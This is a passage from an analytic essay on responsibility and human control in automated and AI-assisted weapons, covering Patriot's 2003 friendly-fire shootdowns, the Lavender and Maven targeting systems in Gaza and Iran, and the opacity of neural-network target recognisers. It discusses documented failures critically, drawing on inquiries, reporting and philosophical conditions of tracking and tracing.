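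According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### Three friendly-fire incidents

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at almost 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and the navigator.

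The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala as Lieutenant Nathan White was flying it back to his aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns.

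### Why the Tornado looked like a missile

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF inquiry, which had the wreckage, the flight data and statements from British and American witnesses. The mistake developed in five steps:

1. The Tornado's descent matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software. These criteria were very broad, because they covered the many different types available worldwide.
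2. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. Coalition aircraft could identify themselves by an encrypted code (Mode 4) or an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check only Mode 4, because nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.
3. The operators saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
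4. They had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
5. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without direct links to its headquarters. The crew launched the missile. Bode and Watts report that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

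The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute was therefore enough time to avoid the mistake, but the crew would have had to wait while a missile seemed to be approaching. Their training had covered generic threats and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Other people had made the mistake more likely before the Tornado took off. Whoever wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. Another procedure covered aircraft with broken transponders, but the Tornado's crew could not follow it without knowing that theirs had failed. Ground staff had tested the transponder before the flight and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission.

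### What the classifier responded to

Neither the RAF inquiry nor the Defense Science Board used the idea of tracking, so applying the condition to their evidence goes beyond what they said.

Patriot's software was supposed to detect hostile missiles. It responded to objects that flew in a certain way and did not answer a radio query. Hostile missiles do both, but so does a friendly aircraft descending towards its base with a broken transponder. The software therefore failed Nozick's third condition, because it might have reported a missile even if the object had not been one. The program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them had a similar flaw, but a designer could have found Patriot's by reading its criteria.

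Bode and Watts point out that if programmers define a target too precisely, the system may miss a real missile that flies slightly slower than expected or arrives from a different angle. But the RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have reduced false alarms without making the battery more vulnerable, provided the intelligence about Iraq's missiles was right.

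The crowded sky made false alarms a much bigger problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. No Iraqi aircraft flew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. If one sortie in a hundred had a silent transponder, and one in a hundred of those looked like a missile at some point, about four friendly aircraft would have appeared as missiles. Almost a third of the missile alarms would have been false, even though the system would have misjudged only one flight in 10,000. In fact, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

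The Defense Science Board thought the system was designed for heavy missile attacks with few friendly aircraft around, and the same software might have been acceptable in those conditions. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the *Los Angeles Times* that if Patriot could not distinguish a missile from an aeroplane, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

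So designers and commanders who applied the tracking condition would have seen reason to change the criteria, the flight routes and the rules for firing, and to supply the missing codes. The RAF inquiry identified all four problems without using the condition, but only after two people had died.

### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired at anything. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready".

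On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found none, and homed in on White's aircraft.

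US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that one battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, although the published summary did not say how.

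These accounts disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. Hawley worked on the Army's later study of the shootdowns and knows the system well, but he wrote his account 14 years afterwards to warn about automation. Central Command's summary is closer to the event but, unlike Hawley's account, offers no explanation of why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

If Hawley is right, Patriot failed to respond even to the intention nearest to it. The director wanted to get ready, which is a very near reason on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, but the weapon fired. The standby arrangement was meant to give humans more control, yet it allowed a routine order to cause a launch. Designers could have prevented this without a theory of moral reasons, by showing the director which batteries were in automatic mode or by requiring a separate command to fire.

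If Central Command is right, the people in charge did decide to fire, because several reports agreed. But the batteries were the same type of system and could easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement with a different kind of sensor would have been.

### Who knew about the problem

Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects could be mistaken for a target. Early studies he worked on suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

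The Gulf War of 1991 changed this. A ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for an operator to manage each step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army was delighted with the system. It initially overstated Patriot's success, claiming that the system had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, and later reduced the figure to 24. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional study, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the best evidence supported between zero and four intercepts.

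In 1992 Hawley warned the people developing Patriot and its training about relying on automatic mode, without success. He also wrote a paper that applied research on human error and automation to air defence. The Army later reduced its crews' training and experience, and similar misidentifications occurred in operational tests. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

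Hawley is describing his own vindication, and the paper was unpublished when he wrote it. Bode and Watts also say that the Army knew its classification software was not completely reliable, kept promising that a technical fix was near, and did not tell operators about the problem. But they rely heavily on Hawley and on research he co-wrote, so their account is not independent confirmation.

The evidence about the transponders is stronger. The Defense Science Board, which had briefings from all the services involved, said that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix the problem.

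This resembles the imaginary case in which programmers know a weapon's limits and commanders accept responsibility for using it, but nobody does both. The Patriot crews surely knew that they might have to answer for shooting down a friendly aircraft. They did not know how often a silent transponder was broken, or which friendly flights the software might mistake for missiles. Other people in the Army and the Pentagon knew much more about these failures, but they were not operating the weapon.

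Yet Patriot may have met the 2018 tracing condition, which requires only one qualified person anywhere in the chain. The officials who dismissed Hawley's warnings could have understood Patriot's limits and seen that others might blame them for ignoring the problem. Unlike the engineer in the ambulance example, they probably also had some power to act.

### What happened to the crews and the system

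Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in "perceived self-defense". American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found that the crew had not been negligent and that nobody had faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

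After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who it thought had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the soldiers had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want any, and told *The Washington Post*, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

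The crews therefore did not become a moral crumple zone, although the tactical director came close. But no one else had to answer for the shootdowns either. The British summary lists the broad criteria, the missing codes and the training as contributory factors, but does not identify who should have corrected them.

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. Getting that permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Patriot did not fire again during the war, and Hawley says that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at. The restriction was still in place in 2017.

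The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. The RAF's commander-in-chief recommended that all crews check their transponders with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training to give Patriot's operators more control.

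Hawley thought these changes fell short. The Army had not made training substantially longer, and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes as in 2003. He also doubted that training alone could solve the problem, because people are bad at staying alert for hours and then taking over in seconds.

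Ships also still misidentify friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that an officer on watch gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

### Whether practice lowers the standard

Bode and Watts think air-defence systems are gradually changing what militaries accept as human control. They catalogued automated features in 28 systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Militaries handed tasks to these systems through a series of software updates, so nobody had to decide openly whether an operator watching a screen with a few seconds to object was enough. Negotiators may assume these systems are under meaningful human control simply because militaries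 have used them for decades.

Bode and Watts find the same conditions in Iran's shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, which killed 176 people. By Iran's account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts suspect that the system was in manual mode. If so, even an operator who makes every decision may have very little control.

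Their legal evidence is weaker. They cite a 1987 US law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences fire, and argue that the Army satisfied it with an operator who did little more than sit at the controls. But the text Hawley quotes concerns strategic defences against missiles in the early phases of flight. Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles near their targets, so the law may never have applied to it.

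The response to the Patriot shootdowns also fits poorly with their argument. If the military had come to accept nominal supervision as appropriate, the Air Force would hardly have taken the batteries out of combat, and the Defense Science Board would not have asked for more human control. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical because nobody reconsidered whether to keep automating air defence. Their four cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often operators supervise these weapons successfully, but they make it plausible that militaries tolerate weak control for years while nothing goes wrong.

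Bode and Watts would raise the standard by requiring operators to understand how the weapon selects targets and where it fails, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the machine's choices. This would protect operators better than the tracing condition does. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a human in the loop can make some very fast defensive systems less effective. Hawley, though a critic of Patriot, agrees that an attack by many ballistic missiles calls for a high level of automation. If operators had to examine every target in such an attack, soldiers and cities could be left undefended, so commanders would need to decide beforehand when to allow automatic fire.

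### What tracing could have demanded before the war

Requiring the Army only to find one person who met the 2018 condition might have changed nothing, since Hawley could have explained the danger and the officials he warned could have learned about it. Veluwenkamp's addition, that the person must also be able to do what their role demands, would have made the requirement more useful. The Army would then have had to name someone who understood how Patriot failed, knew they would answer for those failures, and could forbid automatic mode or self-defence fire.

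That person would have had to collect the reports of close calls from 1991, the incidents in tests and the results of the transponder exercises. They could then have seen that even rare errors would matter in a sky full of friendly aircraft, though they could not have calculated exactly how many aircraft Patriot would shoot down. Hawley says specialists are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with automation, but poor at predicting how many and when.

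They could also have asked someone to compare the software's criteria with the flight procedures for coalition bases. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, so this comparison might have shown that an ordinary landing could look like an attack. The remedy could have been a different route, narrower criteria or an instruction to crews to wait and watch for a change of course.

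If a battery arrived without its communications equipment or Mode 1 codes, the person in charge would also have had to decide how it could operate. They could have kept it from firing in self-defence until the missing items arrived, or accepted the danger to aircraft because the danger to the battery was worse. Commanders were worried about chemical warheads, so they had serious reasons to keep Patriot working against ballistic missiles, but much weaker reasons to let it fire on a supposed anti-radiation missile near an allied air base.

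Someone who knew all this could still have taken the risk. But the second lieutenant in Kuwait would have had a superior who had examined the danger and warned the crew, and the airmen's families would have known whom to ask why the battery was allowed to fire.

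## AI target recommendation in Gaza and Iran

Patriot's software could classify a target and, in automatic mode, fire at it, whereas a target-recommendation system only proposes people or objects to attack and leaves the formal decision to a human. Israeli intelligence officers say their army used such a system, called Lavender, to pick out suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The United States has used another, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

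Most public information about how the two militaries used these systems comes from unnamed officers and officials, and their accounts conflict. The reporting does not cover tracking or tracing, so applying the two conditions to it is a new interpretation.

### From data to a strike

Maven is a program that the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software searches satellite pictures and drone video and draws a yellow box around possible targets. On a single screen, a user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

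People still have to approve the target. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), American staff nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. The table combines these steps with those officers have described for Gaza. The order of the steps can vary.

| Step | How a human reason can enter | How it can be lost |
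|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | An analyst records that a building has become a school. | The note stays in a database that planners do not use. |
| Scoring | Designers choose whose records count as examples of militants. | They include civilians, so the software looks for similar people. |
| Nomination | Commanders decide how high a score must be. | They lower the bar because they want more targets. |
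| Human check | An analyst can reject the target. | The analyst checks something that would not reveal the mistake. |
| Choice of munition | Planners can pick a more precise bomb. | They save precise bombs for more important targets. |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Staff find out who else is in the building. | Software guesses, and nobody checks. |
| Approval | The commander can refuse or wait. | She assumes that somebody else has checked the file. |

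A mistake in an early step is hard to correct later. For example, if a lawyer's file describes a school as a naval facility, the lawyer may apply the law correctly and still approve the attack.

Maven also reduces the number of people involved. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Much of this is probably a real gain. Maven's founding director told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time just gathering data. But it leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

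### What officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in AI targeting. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 lists clues that this kind of machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

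People whose scores passed a threshold went on a list of potential targets, which had about 37,000 names at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people the machine had selected by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

An officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each supposed junior militant, to make sure the target was a man. The military wings of the two groups have no women, so a female target meant the machine had probably made a mistake. This check could not reveal when the machine had wrongly marked a man as a militant. In one error that B. said was common, a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, and the army would then bomb that relative at home.

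According to two of the officers, the army decided in the first weeks that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It preferred unguided bombs for these targets, because precise ones were expensive and scarce. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man entered his family's home.

### The denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from each attack.

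Much of the statement describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be partly true. But the statement and the officers directly contradict each other about whether a predictive system exists. Besides the accounts of its six witnesses, +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that humans make the final decisions. The footage is good evidence that Israel had such a tool before the war, but not that officers later spent 20 seconds on each name.

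Outsiders have been able to verify little since. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the British defence think tank RUSI noted that nobody could fully check the claims without access to the systems, though it thought the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) concludes that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders accepted.

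Israel acknowledges using AI to find targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that a system called the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. According to +972 Magazine, the Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people. The figures of 37,000 people, 10 per cent and 20 seconds are still allegations.

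### What the figures would mean

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. This figure does not measure deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The estimated error rate may also be too low. The list grew when the army lowered the threshold, and the officers did not say which threshold applied when staff checked the sample. Suppose that at a score of 90 the machine marks 20,000 people, of whom 10 per cent are mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 17,000 weaker matches, of whom 40 per cent are mistakes. The list now has 37,000 names and 8,800 mistakes, an error rate of 24 per cent, but an army that did not take a new sample would still believe the rate was 10 per cent.

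Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Checking each for ten minutes would take 26 people working eight hours a day for a month, which is not many analysts for an army at war. A ten-minute check could not replace the army's older procedure, in which officers cross-checked the evidence against each senior militant, but it might be enough to notice that a phone had changed hands.

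The allowance for civilian deaths matters more than the error rate. An allowance of 15 to 20 civilian deaths per attack would permit 1,500 to 2,000 deaths in 100 attacks on supposed junior militants. About ten of the targets would not be militants, so 150 to 200 of those deaths could occur in attacks with no military target. A perfect classifier would prevent these ten attacks, but the policy would still permit 1,350 to 1,800 civilian deaths in the other 90.

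These are limits, not estimates of actual deaths. Killing 15 civilians for every name on the list would have meant 555,000 civilian deaths, while Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in total in the first six weeks.

### When the threshold follows the commanders' reasons

B. said that the army lowered its threshold for attack on days when it had too few targets, because superiors kept demanding more. With the lower threshold, the machine sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers.

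If this is true, Lavender responded very well to its commanders' reasons, since they wanted more targets and got them by changing one setting. Like the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack, they had the kind of control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require for holding them responsible, and the problem lay in their aims.

Lavender fails the tracking condition as Veluwenkamp reads it, which requires a system to respond to normative reasons. A policeman who scored 75 on Monday became a target on Tuesday because the army had run short of people with higher scores, not because he had done anything new. Designers could test for this by changing only the demand for targets, keeping all the facts about a person the same, and seeing whether the person ends up on the list.

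The test should allow for cases where an army may have good reason to accept more uncertainty, such as when it expects an attack within the hour and can't spend a week investigating. A shortage of targets is not a good reason, because it does not make anyone more dangerous.

B. said he trusted the statistical approach more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. This is a serious argument for using software, since an analyst's grief doesn't raise a score. But anger can still affect who is killed if angry people choose the threshold.

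They can also affect the score through the training data. Someone who worked with Lavender's data scientists said they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. A high score might therefore have meant only that a person communicated like a civil defence worker, and an analyst who saw a score of 90 would have had no way to know this.

If *What is Human in Judgment?* is right that the confidence levels the commanders accepted mattered more than time pressure on analysts, the threshold becomes even more important. A designer who took tracking seriously would make the software record who changed the threshold and why, and require a new hand-checked sample after each change. These measures would not stop a commander who was willing to accept the errors, but they would make it harder for her to say later that she had not known about them.

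### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military has confirmed that it uses AI against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that various AI tools helped his forces sift through data, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools. In April he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

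Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cited senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Unnamed sources told the *Washington Post* that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them.

The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", though it works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Times account seems more reliable, because the newspaper had spoken to officials about the military's inquiry.

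American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent checking each target. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent thousands of hours choosing sites before the war.

There is also no good public evidence that Maven makes attacks safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced the software. The fighting may also have changed, so this does not establish that Maven caused the increase, but it gives no support to the claim that AI targeting reduces harm.

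### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school shared a walled compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base.

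The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, though the US government has not accepted responsibility. In March, officials told several newspapers that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. In June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door had caused the damage. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

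As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its own findings on the Iran school strike (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

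The best available explanation of the mistake comes from leaks. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarises. Nobody had linked the tool to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

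It is much less certain that AI contributed. O'Connor notes that media reports citing officials blamed "an over-reliance on AI" along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. But in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, but no published finding establishes that anyone did.

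Albergotti goes too far in concluding that the suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong", because even if people made the original error, a faster system may have made it less likely that anyone would catch it. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that the speed and scale of the campaign might have kept older targets from getting an updated check. One such check, target vetting, is optional under American doctrine, and it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

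If the leaks are accurate, the planners' method tracked an old database entry rather than the building. The method fails Nozick's third condition because the planners would have believed the site was military whether or not it was. This differs from Lavender, where the problem was the commanders' reasons. There is no evidence that anyone in the Minab case wanted to attack a school.

Designers could have found this weakness by asking how a planner would learn that a building had changed its use. They could have connected the databases, given each entry an expiry date, or automatically compared entries with public maps. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. Keeping the list of protected sites up to date also requires staff, and Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection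 office, told the Associated Press that staff cuts had stopped the office's work on the list.

### The analyst, the officer and the developer

B. was an analyst who approved Lavender's targets. If the officers' account is accurate, he knew that about one target in ten was wrong, and surely knew that others might blame him. He therefore arguably meets both clauses of the tracing condition.

But he could not tell which 30 were wrong, and the officers said the army asked them to treat the machine's output almost as an order. The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability, limits what he has to answer for. It would be much fairer to ask why he went along with the procedure than to blame him for failing to notice that one particular man was a civilian.

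The officer who set the threshold is a better candidate. Whoever approved the widespread use of Lavender had the results of the sample, could foresee the mistakes, and had the power to demand better checks. That person would meet both clauses, as well as Veluwenkamp's added requirement of being able to act. The public does not know who it was, and the military denies that any such policy existed.

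The developers may have known things that neither the analyst nor the officer did. The person who objected to the training data understood why Lavender might confuse civilians with militants. Whether he was also accountable for the result depends partly on his role, because a team whose job included warning commanders about the data would share responsibility if it said nothing.

So Lavender probably satisfies the 2018 tracing condition, and more than one person may qualify. If the allegations are true, people who knew enough made the important decisions, so there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. An army can still refuse to name the people who should answer under the condition.

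In Minab the relevant knowledge seems to have been divided, much as in the earlier case of the bus and the dust storm. The analyst who knew in 2019 that the building had changed did not know about an attack seven years later, and the planners of that attack did not know about the school. But the tracing condition depends on what people were *in a position* to understand. The school had its own website, so someone preparing to destroy the building could have looked it up.

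More senior people could also have known the records were unreliable. Bryant said it was well known in the Pentagon that the list of protected sites was out of date, and The Decoder reports that congressional auditors criticised the target database in 2020. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, told the *Washington Post* he had warned since its early days that getting current and accurate data into the system was the biggest challenge.

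"Humans are to blame" is therefore a poor answer to who was responsible. Albergotti's sources pointed to the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, but many of them could not have repaired the database or delayed the attack. Blaming whichever analyst last reviewed the entry would make that person a moral crumple zone. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone, and it is still unclear who approved the target. The families in Minab do not know who was responsible or why, which Sparrow thought they were owed.

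### Whether advice escapes the rules for weapons

As officials and officers describe them, Lavender and Maven require a person to approve the attack, so rules that apply only to autonomous weapons would not cover them.

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In 2026 the company refused to replace this limit with permission for "any lawful use", and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Yet the military was using Claude in Maven during the attacks on Iran. This apparently didn't violate the limit on autonomous weapons, because humans made the final decisions.

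The ordinary laws of war still apply, whether or not software recommended the target. The United Nations mission could assess the attack on the school without first determining what Maven had done. But recommendation software is not subject to any additional requirement about human control, such as a minimum time for a decision or a duty to understand how the system selects targets.

One can reasonably argue that rules on autonomous weapons should leave out AI target recommendation. Armies have long used tools to help find targets, and a rule covering all of them would include equipment as basic as binoculars. A commander can also question a recommendation, wait or ask for more information, which may not be possible once a weapon is in flight.

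But a formal power to refuse can give people very little control. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that target-recommendation software lets people offload the decision about who might live or die, and that the way it presents its suggestions can make people accept them too readily. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a scale of automation that runs from systems offering options that humans can reject to systems that act without human approval. Lavender belongs at the lower end because humans had the formal authority to reject its recommendations. If B. is right that he was only a stamp of approval, it was much closer to the upper end in practice, at least for male targets.

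The tracking and tracing conditions avoid this problem because they apply to the people and the software together, whatever the law calls the software. A rule based on them could cover any system whose recommendations people almost always accept without independent evidence. But whether the rule covers a system would then depend on how an army uses it, and that may change during a war. For example, according to the officers, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool for the first two weeks.

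An army could test for this by secretly adding known mistakes to the list, with safeguards to prevent an actual attack, and counting how many the analysts reject. If it added 100 civilian men and the analysts checked only whether each target was male, they would approve all 100.

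## A target recogniser whose workings nobody can read

An analyst who doubted one of Lavender's names could, given time, have looked at the intelligence behind it. With an image recogniser, there is much less to examine. Suppose an army fits a drone with software that has learned from a million labelled photographs to tell tanks from other vehicles. The software uses millions of learned numbers to turn the pixels of each new picture into a score for "tank", and it raises an alarm if the score is high enough. If it mistakes a school bus for a tank, even the engineers who built it may be unable to say why.

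A machine-learned system is opaque when people cannot see why it gives the outputs it does. Opacity seems to threaten the tracing condition, which requires someone to be in a position to understand what the weapon can do.

### What there is to understand

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if its users lack the training to understand it, if it has too many connections for anyone to examine, or if developers retrain it so often that nobody can finish reviewing one version before the next arrives. A system is opaque in principle if no human could understand it at all. Wood and Rebera think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

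Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because of how they store what they have learned. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that most elements of a traditional scientific model stand for something in the world. In a neural network, many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features, so an engineer might not find a single part that detects gun barrels.

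Understanding the recogniser could mean several things. It could mean knowing its mechanism, which is to say which features of an image lead it to classify an object as a tank, and how it combines them. It could also mean knowing how it behaves under stated conditions, which trials can establish even if nobody can read the network. They might show, for example, that in daylight over open desert it finds 95 of every 100 tanks and wrongly marks 5 of every 100 other vehicles. Finally, it could mean knowing the limits of that evidence. If nobody had tested the recogniser in snow, at dusk or on tanks under camouflage nets, the figures might not hold there.

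A commander who has read only the brochure, for example, can easily know the figures without knowing their limits. Understanding the mechanism would help her find those limits. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes the criteria of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships automatically. They include whether an object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. Devitt thinks these criteria make the gun safe because only offensive weapons could meet them. The loss of the Tornado to a Patriot battery casts doubt on this, but an officer who reads such a list can at least ask which friendly aircraft would match it. Nobody can extract such a list from a neural network, so its users have to discover its limits by testing, and they may not think of the tests that would reveal them.

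### Why most of the alarms are false

Suppose the drone flies over an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks. The recogniser marks 95 per cent of the tanks (its sensitivity) and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other vehicles (its false-alarm rate). It therefore marks 95 tanks and 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are tanks:

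**share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*))**

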